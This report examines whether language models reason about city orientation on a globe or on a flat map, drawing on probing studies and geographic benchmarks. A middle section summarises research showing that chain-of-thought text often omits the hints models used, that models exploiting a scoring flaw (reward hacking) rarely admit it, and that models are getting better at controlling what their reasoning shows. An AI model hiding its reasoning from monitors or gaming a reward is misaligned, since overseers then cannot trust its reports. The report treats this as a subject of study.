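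*The algorithm*, a page in antimeridian's documentation, gives an example of the same failure that the flat-map method has on Perth. A box runs counterclockwise from 140° to 220° east, between 20° south and 20° north. Rewriting 220° as −140° to fit the usual range of longitudes makes the box look clockwise, and twice its signed area changes from +6,400 to −22,400. Some programs then "correct" the order of the corners and display a box centred on the Greenwich meridian, on the wrong side of the world.

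The package finds any jump of more than 180 degrees between neighbouring points, treats that side as going the other way round, and cuts the shape there. Gadomski and Hartzell acknowledge that this fails when a side does span more than half the globe, and that it can fail on complicated shapes round a pole. People who know that the Earth is round write programs that make this mistake, so a wrong answer about Perth would not show that a model lacked the idea of a globe.

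The computers on twelve F-22 fighter aircraft crashed in 2007 when the planes crossed the 180° meridian, according to *n-vector explained*, a page by the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment (FFI). FFI considers the jump in longitude there fairly easy to handle with extra code and the poles much harder. One reason, given in *A Non-singular Horizontal Position Representation* (Gade, 2010), is that near a pole an error in latitude also leads to an error in longitude.

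S2 avoids both problems by storing every place as a unit vector and joining places by shortest paths. Two points 10 kilometres apart on either side of the antimeridian need no special treatment, because the line between them crosses it. Two points 100 metres apart on opposite sides of the North Pole need none either, because the line between them goes over the pole. A straight line between them on the flat map of raw coordinates would instead trace a semicircle on the ground, 50 metres from the pole.

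## Can an evaluator tell which method produced an answer?

Davis knew which formula o1-preview used because the model wrote it out. The formula certainly gives some wrong answers on a globe, but the model would make the same errors only if the written working produced its answers. If something else produced them, there is no particular reason to expect a wrong answer about Perth, or right answers to the nine questions that Davis left out.

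### An answer first, an explanation afterwards

Davis and Aaronson warned in their study of GPT-4 that a language model's explanation may have nothing to do with how it arrived at its answer. The model builds its text from small pieces, choosing each one because it is likely to come next. It writes an answer that is likely to follow the question, and then an explanation that is likely to follow the answer.

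They relied on the explanations anyway, for two reasons. When GPT-4 passed a calculation to an add-on and used the result, the answer clearly came from the add-on. And a numerical answer is hard to get right by accident. One of their problems was to find the chance that a random point in a 100-dimensional box lies close to the box's surface. A model that gives the right answer, about 0.87, has almost certainly done a correct calculation, probably the one it describes.

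Neither reason helps much with a question with two possible answers, because a wrong method will often give the right one. Davis and Aaronson graded the explanations to the calculation-free problems separately from the answers, and the two grades often differed. GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha gave three right answers with explanations they marked wrong. The version with Code Interpreter gave four, one of them with an explanation they marked as nonsense. In a sorting problem, the Code Interpreter version estimated the quantities correctly but then put only a quarter of the pairs in the right order. Davis and Aaronson graded the explanation "None" for all twelve orientation questions, so they evidently did not count GPT-4's remarks about visualizing a map as an explanation.

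o1-preview's working is better evidence than that. Its final answer was one of two words, but a signed area such as −1,162 for the route from Caracas to Amarillo to Quebec is a number, and a model is unlikely to write the correct number without multiplying. What the number leaves open is the last step. A model might calculate a correct area and still choose "clockwise" for some other reason.

Davis and Aaronson warn that a model may draw a formula from one part of its training data and the reasons for using it from another, just because both resemble the question. They had not observed this, but knew of nothing in the technology that would prevent it. An explanation from o1-preview of why the shoelace formula suits cities would therefore be weaker evidence of its method than the arithmetic.

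### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that a model described a method it had not used. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Such a model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and transforms them layer by layer into a probability for each possible next piece of text. The researchers built an approximate copy of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced which features influenced which others on the way to an answer.

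For 36 + 59, the model followed two paths at once. One used the numbers' rough sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits and retrieved, as if from a memorized table, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which was the model's answer.

When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same two paths, with no carrying. They think the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, and separately learned to add without drawing on any explanation.

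The correct answer doesn't reveal the mismatch, because carrying the 1 also gives 95. But the researchers had asked for a one-word answer, so the model explained its method only after answering. o1-preview wrote its calculation before the word "clockwise", so the calculation could affect the answer, since a language model generates each piece of text from everything it has written so far. The addition study is a strong reason to distrust explanations written after an answer, but it is weaker evidence about working written before one.

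### Hints that go unmentioned

This kind of working, written before the answer, is called a chain of thought. Anthropic tested how complete these chains are in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). The researchers gave two models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, questions with a hint about the answer, for example that a Stanford professor favored option A. Some hints were right and some were deliberately wrong. When a model used a hint, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint.

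Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and R1 in 39%. Anthropic also tried to raise the rate by training a model on tasks that reward correct answers. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the rate soon levelled off at 28% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 20% on GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Models that learned to exploit a flaw in the scoring mentioned the flaw in fewer than 2% of cases.

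Davis's test contained something close to the silent hint, because the answers to his questions were already online. A model that remembered them could recall "clockwise", write out the shoelace formula because a solution is expected to include one, and finish with the recalled word. The formula also gives "clockwise", so an evaluator cannot tell from the written working whether the answer came from memory or from the formula.

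The comparison is limited because the models could answer Anthropic's questions without writing out any reasoning, so the text they wrote could differ from whatever decided the answer. The more a problem requires a model to write things down, the less the two can differ.

### Working that the model needs

One reason to take the written formula seriously is that, as *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out, a reasoning model's chain of thought can be part of the computation, holding intermediate results that the model uses later. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, takes a similar view. It suggests treating the text less as a story about the model's reasoning and more as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. A scratchpad can be informative without recording every influence on an answer,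 as long as the model used the numbers written on it.

The flat-map method suits a scratchpad because it takes six coordinates through four subtractions, two multiplications and a final subtraction, with the results of each step used in the next. A model that reliably gets the area right is probably using the intermediate results it wrote down.

An evaluator who can edit a model's written working can test whether its answer came from the formula. Suppose the model has calculated a signed area of −106.94 for the route Chicago, New York, Atlanta. The evaluator changes the number to +106.94 and lets the model continue from there. If the model now answers "counterclockwise", the sign determined its answer. If it still answers "clockwise" and does not remark on the change, something else determined it. If it notices the error and corrects it, the test is inconclusive. A model's accidental mistakes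 can also provide evidence. If a model swapped latitude and longitude, got a positive area for a clockwise route and still gave the right answer, that answer could not have come from the formula.

Davis had no way to tell which method o1-preview had used, because OpenAI hid the model's raw chain of thought and showed users only a summary of it with the final answer.

The argument from need is also getting weaker as models improve. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and have become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. The technical paper behind that report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some properties that make models easy to monitor are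 weakening faster than the institute expected.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without writing out their steps when their initial training leaves them with lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Some changes to a model's internal design have the same effect. Further training by trial and reward, and training on text that other models wrote, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor. In a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover argues that every leading laboratory should publish how its models' perplexity relates to what they can do without a chain of thought.

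This work removes a reason to believe that a model's written steps produced its answer. In 2024 an evaluator could reasonably say that o1-preview was unlikely to get a signed area right without writing down the steps. But the calculation takes only two multiplications and a few subtractions, which is a small job for a model of late 2026. Such a model might write out the shoelace formula without needing it, or answer in one word and show no working. None of this work is about geography, and none of it shows that any particular piece of working is false.

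### Reading coordinates from the inside

Activations are another source of evidence, and one that does not depend on what a model writes. A common tool for reading them is the linear probe. The researcher gives a model the name of a place, say the London Eye, and records the activations a₁, a₂, …, aₙ at one point in the model, usually several thousand numbers. The probe estimates the latitude as a weighted sum:

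estimated latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

A computer chooses the weights w and the constant b to fit places whose latitudes the researcher knows. The researcher then tests the same weights and constant on places left out of the fitting. If they predict those latitudes accurately, the activations contain information about latitude that a weighted sum can extract.

In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark did this with Meta's Llama 2 models in *Language models represent space and time*. Their probes recovered the latitude and longitude of landmarks well enough to draw a recognizable map of the world. The results stayed similar when they changed the wording around the names. They also identified individual units in the network that tracked location.

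But latitude and longitude are the coordinates of the flat map, and the values a longitude probe is fitted to predict jump at the antimeridian. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, also a LessWrong post, jacob_drori (2024) therefore fitted probes to three-dimensional positions, the same coordinates the spherical test uses. The post used a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and Gurnee and Tegmark's collection of 40,000 landmarks. jacob_drori dropped about 7,000 landmarks for which the model could not name the right country. On a fifth of the remaining landmarks, which were not used for fitting, the estimated positions were off by an average of 535 miles, measured in a straight line through the Earth.

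That error is almost eight degrees of arc. A globe this accurate would be good enough for San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, where each city is at least 31 degrees from the great circle through the other two. It might fail for Chicago, New York and Atlanta, because an error of average size in the wrong direction could put Atlanta on the line between the other two. The comparison is rough, since errors that shift neighboring cities together would do less harm.

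The result does show that the activations contain more than a flat map. Along the equator, the first of the three coordinates rises from −1 at the antimeridian to 1 at Greenwich and falls back to −1. A weighted sum of latitude and longitude cannot both rise and fall along the equator, so activations that held only those two numbers could not produce a globe.

The probe might recover a globe from the activations even if they contain nothing globe-like. Suppose one activation is 1 for places in Japan and 0 for all others, another does the same for Chile, and so on. If the probe weights each country's activation by that country's position, it can turn a list of countries into something that looks like a globe. jacob_drori kept only landmarks whose country the model knew, and an average error of about the distance from Paris to Berlin does not rule this out. A stricter test would leave whole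 countries out when fitting the probe.

In a comment under the post, gabrielrecc raised a different objection, that much simpler programs, which only count which place names tend to occur together, might yield a similar result without modelling the world in any deep sense. Another commenter, gwern, agreed that people had long been extracting such knowledge from simple word statistics, but noted that this could also mean the simple programs capture more of the world than people assume. The objection is about where the map came from, and a model that built its map from word counts could still use it to answer questions.

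### Does longitude join up?

Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, asked directly whether models treat longitude as a loop. They worked with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a company's model returns for a piece of text, mainly to help search software find texts with similar meanings. Their approach doesn't require access to the model's interior or fitting thousands of weights.

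Their method takes pairs of "seed" places from opposite ends of a scale, subtracts one embedding from the other in each pair, and adds up the differences. The result, d, is a direction in the space of embeddings. Any other place with embedding c then gets a score:

score = (c · d) / (|c| |d|)

The score is the cosine of the angle between c and d. It is high for places that resemble the seeds at one end and low for places that resemble the seeds at the other. The researchers compared the scores with real coordinates using Pearson's r and Kendall's τ. Pearson's r measures how close the relationship is to a straight line. Kendall's τ measures how well the two orderings agree across all pairs of places, from 1 if every pair is in the right order to −1 if every pair is reversed.

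On a collection of well-known places, with two pairs of seeds and a Google embedding model, τ was 0.615 for latitude and 0.795 for longitude, and r was 0.796 and 0.941. So about 81% of pairs were in the right order from south to north, and 90% from west to east. When the researchers stretched the scores to fit a world map, Stonehenge and Machu Picchu were close to their real positions. The Statue of Liberty was far from its real position, perhaps because it has replicas all over the world, or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words that shift the embedding toward a more general meaning.

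The cities for the loop come from Gurnee and Tegmark's collection and are divided by longitude into three stretches. Only the last stretch crosses the antimeridian.

| Stretch, going east | Kendall's τ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan to Budapest | 0.788 | 0.79 |
| Budapest to Tokyo | 0.451 | 0.70 |
| Tokyo to Manhattan | 0.848 | 0.931 |

The stretch across the Pacific is the best ordered of the three. Feuerstein and colleagues conclude only that the model "may be" capturing a circular longitude, and they are working on a method that fits a circle instead of a line.

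Their τ of 0.848 does count against a purely flat scale, which would give a much lower value. Going east from Tokyo, the real order of six cities is Tokyo, Sydney, Honolulu, Los Angeles, Chicago, Manhattan. A flat scale from −180 to +180, read from high to low, would give Sydney, Tokyo, Manhattan, Chicago, Los Angeles, Honolulu. The two orders agree on 8 of the 15 pairs, so τ is about 0.07. With more cities, a flat scale would give a τ near or below zero.

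But the method could also produce a good order without a loop. With seeds at the two ends of the stretch, it would order American cities correctly if those closer to Manhattan simply had embeddings more like Manhattan's. It could order cities near Tokyo in the same way, even if nothing joined the two groups across the ocean. The researchers also gave the model the country along with the city, as in "Manhattan, United States", so the country names help to separate Asia from America. And the stretch from Budapest to Tokyo did worst even though it doesn't cross the ocean, which the researchers attributed to its cities lying close together. The choice of cities evidently affects the score a good deal.

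Feuerstein and colleagues' work on dates suggests another reason for caution. The same method sorted newspaper articles by date, but it failed on dates outside the period that the seeds came from. They concluded that it was detecting changes in the news rather than a general scale of time. As a check, they also tried randomly chosen seeds for the articles, but they describe no such check for places.

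The geographic results suggest more than one kind of map. One direction in the model's embeddings fits the longitudes of famous places well on a single straight scale, and another puts cities in order across the Pacific. An embedding can hold both because it has hundreds of dimensions. Whether a calculation goes wrong at the antimeridian depends on which direction it uses.

### Having a globe and using it

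o1-preview could have contained an accurate representation of the globe and still answered Davis's questions with the flat-map method. A probe, whose weights the researcher chose, cannot rule this out. It shows that the information can be extracted from the model, but the rest of the model may never use it.

To find out whether a model uses a representation, a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered Austin, and its features suggested that it had first identified the state as Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered Sacramento, so identifying the state had helped produce the answer. They also found a more direct route from the question to Austin working alongside the two-step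 one, so an evaluator may have more than one method to identify.

The researchers ran a similar test on addition. The feature for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, which gives a last digit of 5, is also active in journal citations, where the model predicts the publication year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal began. When they replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

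The same approach would work for cities. Suppose a model answers "clockwise" for Chicago, New York, Atlanta, with no written working. A researcher with a good probe could alter the activations for Atlanta so that the probe places it 16 degrees further north, well above the line between the other two cities. If the model used its internal map, it should switch to "counterclockwise". If the answer stayed the same, either the model was not using that map or the change had missed the part of the activations that affects the answer.

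Testing whether the model uses a flat map or a globe would take a more specific change to its activations. Adding a list of numbers v to the activations changes each probe's estimate by the sum of v weighted by that probe's weights. As long as the longitude probe is not a combination of the three globe probes, some v will raise San Francisco's estimated longitude by 360 degrees and leave its three globe coordinates unchanged. A model that relied on longitude as a plain number would then change its answer for San Francisco, Tokyo, Perth from clockwise to counterclockwise, while a model that relied on the globe would answer counterclockwise both times. However, a shift of 360 degrees might produce activations unlike any the model normally has, and its answer might then be weak evidence of which method it normally uses. Lindsey and colleagues had a mild form of this problem when they replaced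 Texas with a place that was not a US state and had to make a stronger change to the activations.

If the model wrote out its working, the researcher would also have to check the coordinates in the text. Moving Atlanta on the model's internal map might lead it to write a different latitude, and the formula would then give a different direction even if the model used the map for nothing else. If the answer changed while the written coordinates stayed the same, the formula could not explain the change.

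Neither jacob_drori nor Feuerstein and colleagues tried to change an answer in this way, and outsiders cannot try it on o1-preview because OpenAI has not released the model's weights. Even with full access, the attempt may fail. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as the successes.

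## How well do newer models reason about places on a globe?

o1-preview answered three orientation questions, and it is now two years old. In 2025 and 2026 researchers put thousands of questions about directions, distances and coordinates to newer models. None of these studies reports an answer for San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, but several tested skills that the question needs.

Truong, Lau and Qi (2026), in *GPSBench*, wrote 57,800 questions in 17 tasks and tested 14 models. Nine of the tasks are calculations with given coordinates, and the other eight draw on knowledge of real places. The models had no maps, search or code. Most had extended reasoning turned off or set low, although the prompt let them write out a calculation before answering. These are some of the scores, in percent:

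| Model | Distance | Bearing | Four-way direction | Bounding box | Polygon area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 70.7 | 99.7 | 43.4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99.9 | 99.8 | 46.6 | 97.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 99.9 | 99.2 | 69.7 | 100.0 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.2 | 45.1 | 32.4 | 95.8 | 0.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 90.6 | 77.6 | 53.6 | 97.6 | 11.0 |

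A score of 99.9% could mean either that 999 answers in 1,000 were right or that the average error was 0.1%. Truong and colleagues list a tolerance for each task, such as 5° for a bearing, but they also write that they score numerical answers as 100% minus the average percentage error. Either way, GPT-5.1 made very few mistakes on distance and bearing.

### Two bearings are enough

A bearing is the compass direction in which the shortest path to a place sets out, in degrees clockwise from north. With D for the difference in longitude, the formula is

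bearing = atan2(sin D × cos lat₂, cos lat₁ × sin lat₂ − sin lat₁ × cos lat₂ × cos D)

The first quantity in the brackets measures the eastward component of the path's starting direction, and the second measures the northward component. The function atan2 converts the two into an angle. As in the spherical test, longitude enters only through sines and cosines, so its jump at 180° doesn't affect the result.

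Anyone who can calculate bearings can answer an orientation question by comparing two of them. From San Francisco, the bearing is 303.3° to Tokyo and 258.6° to Perth. Perth is therefore 44.7° to the left of a traveller setting out for Tokyo, so the route is counterclockwise, which matches the result of the spherical test. This calculation and the other recalculations in this section are original to this report.

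GPT-5.1's score is good evidence that it calculated bearings on a globe. Truong and colleagues drew the cities from around the world, with a quota for each continent. Under those quotas, about 18% of pairs join Asia or Oceania to the Americas, and many of those routes cross the antimeridian. A model that worked out angles on a flat map would get those routes, and many other long ones, badly wrong. o1-preview's answers about cities in the Americas could not show that it calculated bearings on a globe.

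GPT-5.1 might still have got Perth wrong. In 2023 GPT-4 with Wolfram Alpha had the coordinates it needed and failed at the last step. GPT-5.1 also did much worse when it had to choose between north, south, east and west than when it had to give a bearing, though part of that drop may be due to the answer key. A model that has learned the formula for bearings may still use the shoelace formula when a question contains the word "clockwise".

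### Failures at the antimeridian

Truong and colleagues write that the few failures on bearing questions involved long routes that cross the antimeridian. They give one example, a route from Tacloban in the Philippines to Cimarron Hills in Colorado, for which the correct bearing is 39.77°. GPT-4.1 explained the formula but did not finish the calculation. The researchers judged its intermediate steps correct.

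Davis predicted a different failure. On a flat map of raw coordinates, Cimarron Hills is 229.7 degrees to the left of Tacloban and 27.6 degrees above it, so the bearing would be about 277°, a little north of west. GPT-4.1 did not give that answer. A model could leave a calculation unfinished on any route, and Truong and colleagues don't report how many of the failed routes crossed the antimeridian or what went wrong on the others.

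Polygon area, the task closest to the shoelace formula, hardly tests the antimeridian (the 180° line), because the corners of each polygon are cities on one continent, within 2,000 kilometres of a chosen city. A polygon joining Fiji to Samoa or Tonga could cross the line, but few others could.

The polygons do test whether a model allows for the curve of the Earth. One example is a long, thin triangle between El Mansouria and Beni Enzar in Morocco and Menzel Abderhaman in Tunisia. The determinant from the spherical test also gives its area:

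tan(E/2) = |determinant| / (1 + P·Q + Q·R + R·P)

Here P·Q is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and E is the area on a sphere of radius 1. The determinant is −0.00150 and the bottom of the fraction is 3.950, so E is 0.000760. Multiplying E by the square of the Earth's radius (6,371 kilometres) gives 30,829 square kilometres, which matches the published answer.

The shoelace formula gives 5.36 square degrees, or about 66,000 square kilometres at 111 kilometres to the degree. Correcting for the shorter degrees of longitude at that latitude reduces this only to 54,000. The rest of the error comes from the triangle's long side, which curves north on the globe and removes much of the area. Both methods give a clockwise order, so the flat-map method gets the direction right even though its area is off by a factor of two.

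Nine of the 14 models scored zero on area. For a polygon in Australia, GPT-4.1 named a suitable formula for a sphere, wrote that an "approximate calculation" gave the result, and answered 2,200,000 square kilometres. The correct area is 371,518 square kilometres.

Training helped with some tasks and hurt others. When Truong and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B on 34,680 of their questions, its score on area questions rose from 0 to 25.9%, but its score on bearings fell from 90.5% to 78.2%. If both skills relied on a single understanding of the globe, they should have improved together, though one training run is weak evidence.

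### What a kilometre of noise can show

Truong and colleagues conclude that the models have "genuine coordinate understanding rather than memorization". Their main evidence is a task in which models name the city at given coordinates. Accuracy hardly changed when they moved the coordinates at random, typically by 10 metres to 1 kilometre. Models named the right country in 79–82% of cases, the right province in 46–52% and the right city in 6–9%.

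If a model had memorised the exact digits of each city's coordinates, adding noise to them should have lowered its accuracy. The test makes such memorisation unlikely, but its precision is limited because each level of noise used different cities. Accuracy on provinces was 5.8 points higher with 50 metres of noise than with none. Noise cannot make a place easier to recognise, so differences of that size must come from the choice of cities.

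The test also does not rule out that a model approximately matches coordinates to a memorised list of cities. A kilometre is about 0.009 degrees of latitude, so the nearest city on the list would usually be the same after such a small move. Another of the researchers' tests is evidence against such a list. When given a city's name and latitude and asked for its longitude to within 0.1°, the models scored 8.3% on average, and the best model scored 12.4%.

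Neither test shows whether a model uses the flat-map method, which needs no list of places. The shoelace formula gives −17,776 for San Francisco, Tokyo and Perth, and moving each city by a kilometre would change that result by less than 10. The method would wrongly answer "clockwise" both before and after the move.

### Shortcuts in the answer key

A benchmark's answer key can use the same flat-map shortcut as a model. One task in GPSBench asks for the bounding box of a set of cities, the smallest rectangle of latitude and longitude that contains them all. The answer key takes the lowest and highest latitude and the lowest and highest longitude as the box's edges.

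The longitudes of Tokyo, Auckland and Los Angeles are 139.69, 174.76 and −118.24. The key's rule gives a box from −118.24 to 174.76, which is 293 degrees wide and centred in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A box that runs east from Tokyo across the Pacific to Los Angeles also contains all three cities but is only 102 degrees wide.

The rule gives the smallest box in Truong and colleagues' printed example, which has seven cities from Connecticut to New Zealand. The widest gap between their longitudes is over the Pacific, so the smallest box runs from the lowest longitude to the highest and is about 250 degrees wide. But a model that gave the 102-degree box for Tokyo, Auckland and Los Angeles would be marked wrong. The prompt specifies both a "minimum rectangle" and the minimum and maximum longitude, and for these three cities the two instructions conflict. The models averaged 97.6% on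 the task, and the researchers count it as solved, but the score doesn't measure whether any model can account for longitude wrapping around the globe.

The four-way direction task has a similar problem. A sample question asks whether the direction from (0.06, 34.29), in western Kenya, to (40.25, −8.39), in central Portugal, is north, south, east or west. The published answer is west, but the shortest path starts at a heading of about 321°, which is 39 degrees from north and 51 degrees from west. Even a route on a constant compass heading would run at about 316°, slightly closer to north than to west.

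Comparing the raw coordinates does give west, because the places are 42.7 degrees apart in longitude and 40.2 in latitude. Truong and colleagues write that they derived the answers from bearings, which doesn't fit this example. (Their summary table prints the two points in the opposite order and still gives west, which is wrong by any method.) One example cannot show which rule they used for the other questions. If they did compare raw coordinates throughout, their answer for San Francisco to Tokyo would be east, and a model that rounded a correct bearing to the nearest of the four directions would lose marks. That might explain some of the gap between GPT-5.1's 99.9% on bearings and its 70.7% here.

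Comparing coordinates as if they were on a flat map is not always a mistake, because "north of" has more than one ordinary meaning. Wang (2026), in *DATUM*, discusses a question from MapEval, another set of map questions, that asks for the direction of the Little Mermaid statue from Copenhagen's central station. The statue's bearing from the station is 44.0°, slightly closer to north than east. But its longitude differs from the station's by 0.0344 degrees and its latitude by only 0.0201, so on a flat map of raw coordinates it is mainly to the east. Wang accepts both readings and treats "north" as correct only when the direction is judged by bearing.

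Counting degrees is an odd way to read the question, because a degree of longitude in Copenhagen is little more than half as long as a degree of latitude. The statue is about 2.24 kilometres north and 2.16 kilometres east of the station. Stretching a map east to west never reverses clockwise order, but it can change which compass direction seems to fit best.

Some answer keys are wrong under any reading of the question. According to MapEval's key, the pyramids of Giza are south of Karnak, but they are about 4.3 degrees of latitude north of it.

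### Right answers with broken steps

Wang found that error with DATUM, a program that checks a model's reasoning step by step. A language model first translates the question and the reasoning into precise statements, such as "the distance between these two places is 3.6 kilometres". A conventional program then recalculates each statement from the supplied coordinates. If a word has several recognised meanings, DATUM checks the reasoning under each one.

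Wang ran DATUM on 585 pieces of reasoning by GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. In 427 of them, the final answer matched the key. DATUM confirmed that the written steps led to the answer in only 148 of those 427. In another 222, it confirmed the answer but not that the steps led to it, because the reasoning skipped a necessary step, contained an error or was of a kind the program had no rule for.

Language models are less dependable at this kind of checking. Wang planted one error in each of 283 pieces of reasoning with correct answers, for example by reversing a compass direction. DATUM found 254 of the errors. A language model that judged each sentence separately found 229, and one that judged the reasoning as a whole found 50. Both language models also rejected about a quarter of the final answers, all of which were correct.

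In *UrbanGeoEval*, Bao, Qi and colleagues (2026) found the opposite mismatch, where a model's reasoning looks sound but its answer is wrong. They gave 18 models the coordinates and other facts for 3,148 problems within cities, and scored the reasoning and the final answer separately. On questions about direction, GPT-4o averaged 11.68 points for its reasoning, not far behind the 14.36 of Qwen3.5-397B, the best model overall. But it averaged only 1.80 points for its answers, against 9.74 for Qwen3.5-397B. GPT-4o did far better on questions about distance, averaging 8.55 points for its answers.

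GPT-4o itself awarded the points for reasoning. Bao and colleagues found that its scores agreed well with those of three human experts, and that another judge ranked the models almost identically. Evidently, a model can describe how to find a direction and still fail to find it. Each problem in the study is set within a single city, so the results cannot show whether the methods the models describe would work on a globe.

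### Directions without coordinates

Some questions about direction give no numbers to put into a formula. Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, tested 28 models on 5,760 such questions. In a typical one, somebody walks along the east shore of a lake, and the model has to work out that the lake is to the west. If the shore belongs to an island, the water is to the east instead. A model could invent coordinates for the shore, but only after picturing the scene, as with Davis's question about drawing the digit 6.

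The best model was o1, the finished version of the model Davis had tested, with 92% of answers right. Guessing among the eight compass directions would give 12.5%. Cohn and Blackwell wrote their questions from six templates and varied details that should make no difference, such as whether the person walks or rides a unicycle and whether the text uses "he" or "she". Accuracy changed with these details, considerably for some models. Cohn and Blackwell argue that this would not happen if the models were truly reasoning. That standard may be too strict, since a person who understands the question can also slip on unfamiliar wording, but a model that simply applied a rule about shores would give the same answer whether the person walked or rode a unicycle.

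GPT-4.5 answered every question correctly on five templates but got every question wrong on the sixth, which is about a road rather than a lake, an island or a park. In 91% of those wrong answers, it gave a direction along the road, which was off by 90 degrees. Cohn and Blackwell admit that this template could be worded better, but they also suspect that OpenAI had trained GPT-4.5 on their benchmark. Even o1 got only 55% on the road questions.

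### When a model has the facts and a computer

A model may answer a question about two cities wrongly only because it lacks accurate locations for them. Truong and colleagues added coordinates to ten questions in which the countries' positions are misleading. GPT-4.1 answered seven correctly without the coordinates and all ten with them. Without coordinates, models tended to place Toronto north of Portland, Oregon, because Canada is north of the United States, although Portland is farther north.

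Even this example depends on what "north" means. The shortest path from Portland to Toronto starts at a bearing of about 78°, slightly north of east, but Toronto is at a lower latitude than Portland. A model with the coordinates can therefore reach different answers depending on whether it compares latitudes or calculates a bearing.

Böckling, Nosova and colleagues (2026) separated missing facts from faulty calculation on a larger scale in *MultiGlobeQA*, which has 46,060 questions covering 201 countries and territories. They tested nine models under several conditions. On questions about direction, average accuracy rose from 33% with no help to 85% when the models had all the necessary facts and could write and run Python programs.

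One kind of question in that group, which asks whether place C is to the left or right of the route from A to B, is almost an orientation question. If the route is a direct line, C is on the left when A, B and C run counterclockwise. The 85% also covers simpler questions, such as whether one place is east of another, so it doesn't measure orientation alone. It also doesn't show how the models did on routes across the Pacific, where the answer would also depend on whether the program that produced the answer key treats the coordinates as flat.

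In the same study, models given the facts and Python got 63.3% on geohashes, which are location codes made directly from latitude and longitude, but only 19.9% on codes from S2 and H3, two systems that divide up the surface of a globe. On 61% of the questions about these grids, the models called a function that did not exist, usually one from an old version of the H3 software. Much of the difference may come from out-of-date programming knowledge rather than from models handling flat maps better than globes.

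No model in the main test got more than 68% right across all kinds of question, even with the facts and a computer. Stronger models existed in 2026. Eight of the nine tested were models that researchers can run on their own machines, and the ninth was one of Google's smaller ones. Böckling and colleagues also gave 109 questions to Claude Fable 5.1, a far stronger model from Anthropic, which got 73.4% right, compared with 64.2% for the best of the nine when it could reason at length. The 109 questions were not a random sample, and Fable 5.1 answered them only once, using Anthropic's own software for running programs.

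## What have other tests found when they separate a shortcut from the intended method?

A test can distinguish two methods only if it includes questions on which they give different answers. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, wrote such questions for programs that judge whether one sentence implies another. They suspected that the programs used three rules of thumb. The simplest is to answer "yes" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. The other two are to answer "yes" when the second sentence appears within the first as an unbroken run of words or as a complete phrase. These rules work on most ordinary pairs of sentences, but the first rule fails, for example, because "The judge thanked the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer thanked the judge". Their collection, HANS, has many pairs on which the rules fail, and BERT, then one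 of the best language models, did very badly on them. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many failures of neural networks have this form, which they called shortcut learning. A shortcut gives right answers on the test at hand but not across the wider range of cases the test is meant to represent.

The flat-map method is a shortcut by that definition, though an unusual one. Shared words are a surface cue with no logical connection to implication, whereas the shoelace formula does calculate orientation for any three places inside its domain of validity (the set of cases in which a procedure gives right answers). Anyone can also work out in advance where the formula will fail. Later studies have found both kinds of shortcut.

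### Good predictions without Newton's law

In the early seventeenth century Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses with the sun at one focus, which is enough to predict where a planet will be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. A model that predicts orbits well could be using either man's discovery or neither.

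Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems. It learned to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones, with an R² above 0.9999 on systems it had never seen, where 1 is a perfect fit. The researchers then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, using the true force for 1% of the observations from our own solar system. Its force predictions for the rest were poor. A simple comparison program that received the true masses, positions and velocities predicted the forces well from equally few examples.

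Vafa and colleagues repeated the exercise with thousands of simulated systems and had a program search for the formula that best fitted the model's forces. Five samples gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When the search used the comparison program's forces, it found Newton's law every time. They conclude that the model behaves as if it had separate rules of thumb for separate tasks.

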